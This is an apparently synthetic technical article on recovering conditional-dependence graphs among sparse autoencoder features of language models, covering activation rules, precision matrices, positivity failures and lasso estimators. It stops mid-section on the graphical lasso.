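# Dependency Graphs among Learned Features: When Sparse Estimation Recovers Them

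## Learned features and the graphs drawn over them

A dependency graph over learned features shows statistical relations inside a neural network. Its nodes are *features*, which are directions in the network's internal state that researchers extract by training a second network on those states. Its edges join pairs of features whose activity is related in some stated sense. These graphs are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internals of trained models. Most of the theory comes from statistics, where recovering a graph from a sample of data is called structure learning.

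A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. The individual entries of the vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions by placing them along directions that overlap slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this as a hypothesis, since neurons with several meanings can arise without it. Superposition is still the main reason people look for directions instead of neurons, and the standard tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder.

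### The table of codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of $M$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$ in activation space, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on the token. The list $f(x)$ is the token's *code*, and the features with non-zero entries form its *support*. Training keeps both the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the support small.

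SAE designs differ mostly in the function $\sigma$, which determines which features count as active. Older SAEs set negative values to zero and penalized the sum of the activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that this penalty acts on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the recorded strengths are too low. Three newer rules avoid this problem. Below, $z_i$ is the encoder's raw value for feature $i$, before $\sigma$ is applied.

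Under *TopK*, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the others, so every token has exactly $k$ active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Barez and colleagues put commonly reported values of $k$ between 32 and 150. Fixing $k$ affects co-occurrence counts, since a feature can be zero on a token merely because $k$ others had larger values there.

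Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active features vary by token. During training, *BatchTopK* keeps the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ is only the average number kept per token. In one of their SAEs, the count ranged from one active feature on some tokens to more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

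*JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and sets $f_i = z_i$ if $z_i > \theta_i$ and $f_i = 0$ otherwise. Gemma Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, uses this rule, and many published feature graphs are built from features computed this way.

Running $N$ tokens of text through the model and then the SAE yields a table with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, one code per row. Estimators of feature dependence start from this table, which is almost entirely zeros. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and about 80 or 160 active per token, so between 0.1 and 1 percent of the entries are non-zero. Two independent features that each fire on 0.5 percent of tokens will fire together on about 25 tokens in a million.

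The table also leaves out the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The source document of each row is lost too, unless the researcher records it separately.

### From a list to a graph

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) observes that most descriptions of features take them one at a time, through the tokens that activate them most strongly or through their decoder directions, which produces a long flat list. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) found such lists of little use on their own, because a single sentence can activate thousands of features across a model's layers, many of them for punctuation or formatting, and related ideas are scattered across several entries. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that an SAE can do well on the usual measures of reconstruction,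 sparsity and single-feature quality even when the relations among its features are incomplete or misleading.

A graph could show which features split a concept between them, which belong to the same topic, and which feed into which. These are different relations, and published graphs use at least three kinds of edge.

| Kind of edge | Condition for an edge between A and B | What the edge depends on |
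|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | A and B tend to fire on the same tokens or passages | the text sample |
| Conditional dependence | A and B are still related given the values of all other features | the text sample and the list of other features |
| Attribution | A contributes directly to the model's computation of B | the model's weights and, usually, one prompt |

Several groups drew co-activation graphs over SAE features in 2024. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They counted two features as co-occurring when both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, converted the counts into a similarity score, and clustered the features by it. They called the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. One lobe was most active on code and mathematics, and they found it with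 all five similarity scores they tried.

The lobes also occupied distinct regions in the space of decoder directions. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels in one test, and 74 better than with random directions in another, so chance does not explain the link between firing together and lying close together. These tests do not explain why any two features in a lobe fire together. With blocks of 256 tokens, a shared document topic would be enough to make them do so.

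In the same year Clarke and colleagues, whose work Winnicki and colleagues describe, built graphs of latent co-occurrence within single layers. They found tight communities of features and also hub-and-spoke patterns. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of cases where both features fire by the number where at least one does:

$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

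If A fires in 100 sentences, B in 80, and both in 60, then $J = 60/120 = 0.5$.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, extended the graph across the layers of GPT-2 small, with some 300,000 features and over six billion possible edges between adjacent layers. They computed four measures on 10 million tokens, including "necessity", the share of a later feature's firings on which the earlier feature also fired. By this measure, a layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, much like a logical AND. Other features persisted across layers. A feature for panic, for example, had a near-copy in each of the next layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. They also set some earlier features to zero to see whether the later ones changed. Correlation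 was only weakly related to the causal effect, and they concluded that the edges are primarily correlational.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built graphs from single prompts instead of a large corpus. They joined features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations over the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, dropped features that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, and took the remaining connected components. One component corresponded to China and another to capital cities. When they switched off the China component in a prompt about China's capital, the model's top answer changed from Beijing (97 percent probability) to Madrid (39 percent). Replacing one country's component with another's produced the other country's answer in 96 percent of cases; the corresponding figure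 for a set of verb tasks was 48 percent. These results support treating the components as units, but they are weak evidence for any single edge, because a correlation over the tokens of one short prompt is very noisy.

Attribution edges come from the model's weights. Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues released in 2025 and Barez and colleagues describe in detail, first swaps the model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that transform every token's vector separately) for *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from its input. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ in a later layer then has the weight

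$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \; v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

The source writes the direction $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, scaled by its activation $z_s$. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries that direction forward through the rest of the network, and the weight measures how far the result lines up with the direction $v_{\text{in},t}$ that the target reads. The method freezes the attention patterns and blocks routes through other features, so the weight covers only the source's direct influence on the target for that one prompt.

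Winnicki and colleagues used a biology textbook to draw a co-occurrence graph and a transcoder graph over the same set of features. The co-occurrence graph placed features from the same chapter near one another, but they had chosen the nodes partly by chapter statistics, so this agreement with the chapters is less independent than it looks. They needed the transcoder graph because co-occurrence could not show which concepts support which others on a given sentence.

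Published graphs of conditional dependence are newer and fewer. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* presents such graphs over Gemma Scope features, and neither raw correlation nor decoder similarity explains them well. An edge in these graphs can join two features of the same SAE. The encoder computes both features from the same activation vector in a single step, so their dependence must come from the text, the model's earlier layers, or the SAE itself, rather than from one feature being used to compute the other.

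### Conditional independence and the precision matrix

Features can fire together for indirect reasons. Shen and colleagues list several, including redundancy and transitive ancestry, in which A relates to B and B to C, so A and C also look related. *Methods for Recovering Conditional Independence Graphs* (Shrivastava and Chajewska, 2022) gives an example in which studying raises grades, and higher grades raise the chance of graduating. Studying therefore correlates with graduating, but in this simplified example, hours of study don't help predict graduation once a student's grades are known.

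Formally, two variables $X_i$ and $X_j$ are *conditionally independent* given the rest if

$$p(x_i \mid x_j, x_{\text{rest}}) = p(x_i \mid x_{\text{rest}})$$

where "rest" means all the other variables. The conditional-dependence graph joins $i$ and $j$ exactly when this equation fails. Checking it directly would require the full joint distribution of thousands of features, so researchers usually turn to a linear substitute, the *partial correlation*. To compute it, predict $X_i$ by linear regression from all variables except $X_j$, and predict $X_j$ from all variables except $X_i$. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors.

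One matrix inversion gives every partial correlation at once. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, its inverse $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$ is the *precision matrix*, and

$$\rho_{ij \cdot \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\,\Theta_{jj}}}$$

A zero off-diagonal entry in $\Theta$ therefore means a zero partial correlation. When the variables are jointly Gaussian, it also means conditional independence, and the non-zero off-diagonal entries of $\Theta$ are exactly the edges of the graph. Dempster based a method called covariance selection on this fact in 1972, and the approach in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* descends directly from it.

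SAE codes are far from Gaussian, and without that assumption the equivalence between zero partial correlation and conditional independence can fail in both directions. Two features may have zero partial correlation and still depend on each other non-linearly. They may also be conditionally independent but have a non-zero partial correlation, if both depend non-linearly on a third feature.

A chain of three features shows the arithmetic. Let A and B have correlation 0.6, B and C also 0.6, and A and C 0.36. All three pairs are correlated, so a co-activation graph with a threshold of 0.3 is a triangle. With only one other feature to account for, the partial correlation of A and C is

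$$\rho_{AC \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.36 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{0.64} = 0$$

The precision matrix has its zero in the matching place:

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1.56 & -0.94 & 0 \\ -0.94 & 2.13 & -0.94 \\ 0 & -0.94 & 1.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

The partial correlation of A and B is 0.51, and that of B and C is the same. The triangle has become a chain, A–B–C, because B accounts for all of the linear association between A and C.

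A cutoff of 0.5 on the plain correlations would remove the false edge here, but no single cutoff works for every chain. If the direct links have correlations of 0.9, the two ends correlate at 0.81, so a cutoff high enough to remove that false edge would also remove the direct links of 0.6 in the first chain. Accounting for other features can also add an edge. If A and C are uncorrelated but each has correlation 0.6 with B, as might happen if B fires for a combination of the two, the same formula gives $-0.36/0.64$, or about $-0.56$, for A and C.

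### Competing explanations for an estimated edge

The chain example used exact correlations, but a researcher has only a finite table of codes, in which the estimated partial correlation of A and C will almost never be exactly zero. A dictionary of 16,384 features also contains about 134 million pairs. Sparse estimators are therefore appealing. One example is the *lasso*, a form of regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. For a remaining edge to be a fact about the features, it must at least not be the result of the penalty, confounding, or structure that the analysis discarded.

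The analyst chooses the penalty. Too small a penalty lets sampling noise leave a false edge between A and C, while too large a penalty removes the true edge between A and B as well as the false one. Under some correlation patterns, the lasso selects wrong edges even with unlimited data.

Confounding can occur even without estimation error. If B is missing from the table, because the SAE never learned a feature for it or because a screening step removed it, nothing is left to account for the link between A and C, and their partial correlation becomes 0.36. The resulting edge correctly describes the two remaining columns, but it does not belong to the chain, and more data will only bring the estimate closer to 0.36.

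Discarding information can cause a similar error even when B is included. Suppose A, B and C are jointly Gaussian and the researcher records only whether each is above or below its median. The correlations fall from 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36 to about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.23, and the partial correlation between A and C rises from zero to about 0.08, because the two-valued version of B no longer accounts for all the dependence between A and C. Reducing SAE codes to "active" or "not active" carries the same risk, though the size of the error will differ. Pooling tokens from unrelated documents into one sample is also risky, because a document's topic can drive both features and the table has no column for topic.

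## Deciding what an edge should mean and whether the graph exists

Whether an estimated edge is correct depends on the target, which is a property of a probability distribution over a stated list of variables. If the analyst changes the variables, how they are recorded, or the text, the distribution changes, and the edges the analyst would find with unlimited data may change too.

### Choices that fix the target

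The variables can be the codes or the concepts the codes stand for. The table contains only the codes, so a graph over concepts needs an extra assumption about how features match concepts, and a one-to-one match is doubtful. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs often spread a continuous concept over several features, each covering part of its range. These features can be mutually exclusive, which creates edges between them that have no counterpart in a graph where the concept is a single node.

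The list of features also depends on the SAE's design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that a JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, while TopK features divide the space by angle. In their experiments, different designs recovered different concepts from the same activations. Two SAEs trained on the same layer can therefore have different true graphs without either being wrong.

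The graph also depends on whether the data record each feature's strength or only its support, meaning whether it is on. Suppose A and B fire independently, but both of their strengths grow with the length of the activation vector. Their strengths are then dependent but their supports are not, so only the strength graph has an edge between them. Discarding strength can also add an edge, as the median split of the Gaussian chain did, and this can happen in sparse codes too. Let B be weak on half of the tokens where it fires and strong on the other half. Given B's strength, A and C fire independently of each other, each with probability 0.1 when B is weak, 0.9 when B is strong, and 0 when B is off. Given only that B is on, each fires half the time, but they fire together on 41 percent of those tokens instead of the 25 percent expected under independence. The support graph therefore has an edge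 between A and C that comes from discarding B's strength.

The choice of layers determines which near-duplicate features enter the table. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.6, and the next layer contains a copy of B that correlates with it at 0.98 and relates to A only through B. Adding that layer cuts the partial correlation of A and B from 0.6 to 0.15. Balcells and colleagues found near-copies of this kind in GPT-2 small. The choice of corpus also matters, because a feature that never fires on the chosen text is constant there, which makes it independent of every other feature and removes all its edges.

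Finally, the analyst must choose which variables to condition on. A variable's neighbours are the smallest set of variables in the available pool that makes the others in the pool irrelevant to it. *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice* (Amini, Aragam and Zhou, 2026) studies how this set depends on the pool. The set stays the same over whole ranges of pools and then switches. A graph that conditions on everything records one of these sets for each variable.

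Conditioning on everything also means conditioning on effects, which can add edges. In GPT-2 small, the Estonia feature depends on Baltic-places and place-names features in an earlier layer. Even if those two features were independent in the text, they would be dependent given the Estonia feature, because when it is off, a token with a place name is less likely to involve the Baltic. A graph of the earlier layer alone would leave them unconnected. More generally, without hidden common causes, the full conditional-dependence graph contains every direct causal link, plus a link between any two variables that share a direct effect. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) relies on this relation.

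### Missing edges and factorised distributions

The definition of the graph gives one independence statement for each missing edge, but people usually read more from a drawing. If every path between two clusters passes through a single feature, people conclude that the clusters are independent given that feature. Statisticians call this stronger reading the global Markov property, and the Hammersley-Clifford theorem justifies it.

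A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. The theorem states that a strictly positive distribution satisfies all the independences of a graph exactly when it has the form

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{C}\phi_C(x_C)$$

where $C$ runs over the cliques, each $\phi_C$ is a positive function of the variables in that clique, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the chain A–B–C this gives $p(a,b,c) = \phi_1(a,b)\,\phi_2(b,c)/Z$. With $b$ held fixed, one factor varies only with $a$ and the other only with $c$, so A and C are independent given B. The Ising model, which *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) uses as its example, has one factor per edge, $e^{-J_{ij}x_i x_j}$, and a missing edge is a coupling $J_{ij}$ of zero.

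Factorization implies conditional independence without assuming positivity, but the converse requires it. The usual proof of the converse expands $\log p(x)$ into a sum of terms, one for each subset of variables, and computes each term from patterns in which all variables outside the subset are off. Conditional independence makes the term zero for any subset containing two variables not joined by an edge, so only the terms for cliques remain. If any of the patterns used has probability zero, its log probability is undefined and the proof fails.

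*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) recounts that Hammersley and Clifford disliked the condition and held back their theorem while they tried to remove it. In 1974 their student Moussouris showed that the theorem can fail without it. His counterexample has four on/off variables in a ring, with only eight of the sixteen patterns possible. The variables satisfy every independence the ring implies, but their distribution does not factorise over its edges.

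A worse failure needs only three variables. Let A, X and Y be exact copies of one coin flip. Given Y, X adds nothing about A, and given X, Y adds nothing about A. The same holds for every other pair, so the conditional-dependence graph has no edges even though the three variables are identical. The rule that fails here is the *intersection property*:

$$A \perp X \mid Y \ \text{ and } \ A \perp Y \mid X \ \Longrightarrow\ A \perp (X, Y)$$

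where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Full positivity guarantees it, but Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, describes a weaker condition that is also enough. Write the possible values of X in one column and those of Y in another, and draw a line between two values if they can occur together. If the lines connect everything into one piece, the property holds for that pair. For two on/off features, any three of the four joint states suffice. Features that never fire together therefore pass, as long as each sometimes fires alone and sometimes neither fires. The test must also pass within every possible state of any other features in the conditioning set.

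In *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, Peters (2014) proved a similar condition for continuous densities. His counterexample also applies to JumpReLU strengths, which are either zero or above a threshold. Suppose two features always fire together, with strengths that vary separately above their thresholds, and a third feature depends only on whether those two fire. Given the strength of either one, the third is independent of the other, so neither has an edge to the third.

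### Faithfulness and cancellation

So far we have inferred independence in the data from separation in the graph. A distribution is *faithful* to a graph when the converse also holds, so that every independence in the data appears as a separation. *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (Sadeghi, 2017) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution to be faithful to some graph, and many distributions do not meet them.

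Undirected graphs are especially limited because conditioning on more nodes can block a path but never open one. If the two place features are independent but become dependent when the analyst conditions on the Estonia feature, no undirected graph can show both facts. The graph must include an edge between them, which hides their independence in the text as a whole. The extreme case is an exclusive-or relation, one of the violations that *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists. Let A and B fire independently on half of all tokens, and let C fire when exactly one of them does. Every pair is independent, so a co-activation graph is empty. Given any one feature, the other two determine each other, so the conditional-dependence graph is a triangle.

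Cancellation can hide a direct causal effect. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work through a system of three variables with independent noise terms of variance 1:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2,\qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The precision-matrix entry for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $a_{13}a_{23} - a_{12}$, which is zero when $a_{13} = a_{23} = 0.8$ and $a_{12} = 0.64$. The graph then has no edge between $X_1$ and $X_2$, even though $X_1$ drives $X_2$ directly and their correlation is 0.54. This happens because conditioning on their shared effect $X_3$ creates a negative dependence that exactly offsets the direct one. The missing edge correctly represents conditional independence and is wrong only if read as a claim about mechanism.

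The standard defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. Uhler and colleagues accept this but show that near-cancellations are common, and with finite data an analyst cannot tell a partial correlation of zero from one slightly above it. The share of coefficient settings that produce a dependence weaker than 0.01 can be large even in sparse graphs of ten nodes. Their result concerns methods that test many conditioning sets for each pair. A method that always conditions on all the other variables uses one set per pair, so it has fewer chances to fail. However, training tunes a network's coefficients, so a defence that treats them as random draws is weaker for features than for most natural systems.

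### Dictionaries with exactly k active features

A TopK SAE violates positivity by construction. Let $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, so that $\sum_i s_i = k$ on every token. For any two features, if $k$ of the other $m-2$ are active, both are off, and if $k-2$ are active, both are on. If $k-1$ are active, exactly one of the two fires, so they are dependent given the rest. Since this holds for every pair, the true support graph is complete.

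This requires that, for each pair of features, some set of $k-1$ other features can be active with either member of the pair. If the other features always determine which of the two fires, neither varies once the others are known, and the edge disappears. TopK codes can also have fewer than $k$ non-zero entries, since Hindupur and colleagues define the rule as allowing at most $k$. The opposition is then imperfect, but the edge remains because the pair still cannot fire together when $k-1$ others are active.

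Plain correlations barely register any of this. Suppose the SAE chose its $k$ features at random, and let $v$ be the variance of each $s_i$ and $c$ the covariance of each pair. The sum is constant, so its variance is zero:

$$0 = m v + m(m-1)c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{m-1}$$

For $m = 256$ the correlation is about $-0.004$. The same calculation applies when we condition on only some of the other features. If the conditioning set leaves out $q$ features besides the pair, the pair belongs to a group of $q+2$ interchangeable features with a fixed total, so its partial correlation is $-1/(q+1)$.

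| Features left out of the conditioning set ($m = 256$) | Partial correlation of any pair |
|---|---|
| 254 (plain correlation) | −0.004 |
| 99 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 |

In the last row the covariance matrix has no inverse, because the columns of the table always add up to $k$. Software that substitutes a pseudo-inverse would return a partial correlation of $+0.004$ for every pair, which has the wrong sign and a magnitude 255 times too small.

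BatchTopK weakens the constraint by applying it to a whole batch. With 256 features, a batch of 1,000 tokens and random selection, two features on the same token have a correlation of about $-0.000004$, even given all the other features on that token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection and removes the constraint. JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, never imposes it. Training still discourages both designs from using two features where one would do, so near-substitutes may exclude each other. This dependence varies from pair to pair, and the activation rule does not impose it on every pair.

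### Many features computed from one vector

All the features of an SAE are functions of the same activation vector, and there are more features than the vector has dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B the vector has $d = 2{,}304$ entries, and a common dictionary size is $M = 16{,}384$. The encoder's raw values $z$, before the activation rule, have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z) = W_{\text{enc}}\,\operatorname{Cov}(x)\,W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}$$

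The rank of this matrix is at most $d = 2{,}304$, so at least $16{,}384 - 2{,}304 = 14{,}080$ of its eigenvalues are zero and it has no inverse. More data would not help, because the deficiency is a property of the distribution itself. Any 2,304 raw values with linearly independent encoder rows determine the activation vector, and therefore all the other raw values.

The graph of raw values is therefore empty, for the same reason as the graph of three copied coins. If the encoder rows still span the whole space after any two are removed, the remaining features determine both members of every pair. Both members are then constants given the rest, and constants are independent. In one of Boege's abstract examples, every pair is likewise independent given the others, although the variables depend on one another.

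The same problem arises in causal graphs with deterministic nodes. In *Causal Networks*, a 1988 workshop paper later posted online, Verma and Pearl (2013) describe a rule they developed with Geiger for reading independences from such graphs. Ordinarily, known variables block a path through a chain or a common cause if they include the middle node. Under the extended rule, they also block a path if they determine the value of a node on it. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proves that a later version, D-separation, is equivalent to expanding the conditioning set to include everything the known variables determine, then applying the ordinary rule. For raw SAE values, the expanded set contains every feature, so every pair is separated.

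Algorithms that ignore determinism delete real links. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X→Y→Z in which Y is a function of X. Y and Z are then independent given X, so the widely used PC algorithm removes the true edge Y–Z. It also removes X–Z, which leaves Z isolated. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) surveys remedies, including removing the deterministic variables or adding tests that detect them. Neither transfers easily to an SAE, because a great many different sets of 2,304 features could serve as the basis, and the features left out of the chosen set would count as deterministic.

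The activation rule helps because, under JumpReLU, the code gives the exact value of $z_i$ only when feature $i$ is active. Otherwise it gives only the bound $z_i \le \theta_i$. A token with 80 active features therefore supplies 80 equations and 16,304 inequalities for 2,304 unknowns. The equations leave at least 2,224 dimensions free, and although the inequalities narrow the range within them, the rest of the code generally does not fix a feature's value.

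For a one-dimensional example of the rule, let $x$ be a standard normal variable with $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$. The raw values have a correlation of $-1$ and a covariance matrix of rank 1. Setting negative values to zero changes the correlation to about $-0.47$ and makes the matrix invertible. But exactly one of the two features always fires, so two of the four on/off patterns still have probability zero.

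The same limit applies at full scale. Each threshold is a flat boundary in activation space, and by a standard result in geometry, $M$ such boundaries divide a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{M}{i}$$

regions, each with one on/off pattern. This is less than $2^M$ whenever $M > d$. Three thresholds on a line, for instance, allow at most four of eight patterns. So the supports of a JumpReLU SAE with more features than dimensions can never satisfy the positivity condition of Hammersley and Clifford. This does not make the graph empty, since the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it removes the theorem's guarantee that the drawing supports the global reading.

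Near-determinism is the more practical worry. If several features represent almost the same part of the activation vector, each can be predicted almost exactly from the others, which leaves little variation for estimating an edge. Small changes in the data may then cause large changes in the inverse of the code's covariance matrix. Exact duplicates, with identical encoder rows and thresholds, keep the matrix singular whatever the rule.

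### Whether a sparse approximation is enough

One reply is that a sparse approximation is enough, because it can still describe the main dependencies. Verma and Pearl make a related case for *independence maps*, graphs in which every missing edge stands for a true independence but some edges may be unnecessary. They consider an efficient map often preferable to an unwieldy exact one. Shrivastava and Chajewska point out that the complete graph is an independence map for any distribution, so the useful maps are those from which no edge can be removed without implying a false independence. For positive distributions there is exactly one such map. Verma and Pearl add that when some combinations of values cannot occur, uniqueness fails and no effective method exists for constructing even one. Sparse estimates also drop weak edges and so assert independences that do not hold, which independence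 maps never do.

How much this matters depends on how unequal the dependencies are. When a TopK SAE chooses features at random, all pairs have the same partial correlation, and no sparse graph approximates the complete one better than any other with as many edges. An estimator that returned 500 edges would be selecting on noise. Features of real text are far from interchangeable, and an analyst can define the edges as departures from random choice. One way is an Ising-type model restricted to patterns with exactly $k$ active features:

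$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big), \qquad \sum_i s_i = k$$

Random choice then corresponds to equal $h_i$ and no couplings. The couplings are not unique, because adding $a_i + a_j$ to every $J_{ij}$ and subtracting $(k-1)a_i$ from every $h_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pair with zero coupling in one version of the model can therefore have a non-zero coupling in another. Picking the version with the most zeros is sensible if few pairs truly interact, but this assumes sparsity, so the graph cannot be evidence for it.

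A better repair for determinism is to change the nodes. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) observes that near-deterministic relations can break faithfulness among the components of a vector even when faithfulness still holds between whole vectors. Merging near-duplicate features into groups and drawing edges between the groups applies the same idea, but requires a defensible way to form the groups.

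Analysts can also use fewer features than the activation vector has dimensions. With 256 features from a dictionary of 16,384, the raw values can have an invertible covariance matrix, and under random selection the exact-$k$ constraint contributes a partial correlation of only $-0.00006$. However, the other 16,128 features are no longer conditioned on, so any of them can be the missing B in the chain A–B–C.

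## Lasso estimators and the conditions under which they find the right edges

Even when the target graph exists, the inverse of a sample covariance matrix rarely contains exact zeros, and the matrix has no inverse when there are fewer tokens than features. Lasso estimators return a sparse graph in either case. But the penalty that produces the zeros also biases the estimates, and this bias causes the false edges that persist with unlimited data.

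### Regressing each feature on the others

Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the nodewise lasso in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*. It predicts one feature at a time from all the others. For feature $a$ it solves

$$\hat\theta^{a} = \arg\min_{\theta:\,\theta_a=0}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\|X_a - X\theta\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

where $X_a$ is the column of $n$ recorded values, $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. With unlimited data and no penalty, the coefficient on feature $b$ is $-\Theta_{ab}/\Theta_{aa}$, which is zero exactly when the precision-matrix entry is zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are therefore the estimated neighbours of $a$.

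Penalizing the number of non-zero coefficients would express sparsity more directly, but the search over sets of features is then too large to carry out. A squared penalty is easy to compute but never gives exact zeros. Among penalties that sum a fixed power of the absolute coefficients, only the first power gives both exact zeros and a convex problem, meaning one in which any local minimum is also global.

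The lasso penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps. When the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that would cross it. Selection also depends on the predictors' units of measurement. *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2025) shows that when predictors are uncorrelated, a predictor with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ enters the model only if its standardised version has a covariance with the target above $\lambda/(2\sigma_j)$. An on/off feature that fires on 0.5 percent of tokens has a standard deviation of 0.07, and one that fires on 20 percent has 0.40, so the threshold is almost six times as high for the rare feature.

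Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend scaling all variables to the same variance for this reason. Freijeiro-González and colleagues warn that scaling can lead to wrong selections when predictors are correlated. But scaling does not change which partial correlations are zero, and features have no natural common unit, so it is the more defensible default for a feature graph.

Each pair of features appears in two regressions, $a$ on $b$ and $b$ on $a$. The true coefficients are either both zero or both non-zero, but one estimate can be zero when the other is not. The AND rule draws an edge only if both estimates are non-zero, and the OR rule draws one if either is. In a simulation with 1,000 variables, 1,747 true edges and 600 samples, Meinshausen and Bühlmann adjusted the penalties so that the two rules returned the same number of edges. Each rule found 1,109 true edges and two false ones, and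 the rules had 907 true edges in common.

### Estimating the whole precision matrix

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, gave a fast algorithm for what is now called the graphical lasso. It estimates all entries of the precision matrix together:

$$\hat\Theta = \arg\min_{\Theta \succ 0}\ \operatorname{tr}(\Theta\hat\Sigma) - \log\det\Theta + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}|\Theta_{ij}|$$

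Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance matrix, and the constraint $\Theta\succ 0$ keeps the estimate positive definite, as a valid precision matrix must be. The first two terms measure misfit under a Gaussian model. The estimate is symmetric, so it avoids the need to reconcile conflicting regressions. In the slowest cases, the algorithm took about a minute for 1,000 variables. Shrivastava and Chajewska list later solvers that handle up to a million, so computing time need not rule out a dictionary of 16,384 features.

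The estimate's behaviour is easier to see through the covariance matrix it implies, $W = \hat\Theta^{-1}$. At the optimum,

$$W_{ij} = \hat\Sigma_{ij} + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat\Theta_{ij}) \ \text{ for joined pairs}, \qquad |W_{ij}-\hat\Sigma_{ij}| \le \lambda \ \text{ for the rest.}$$

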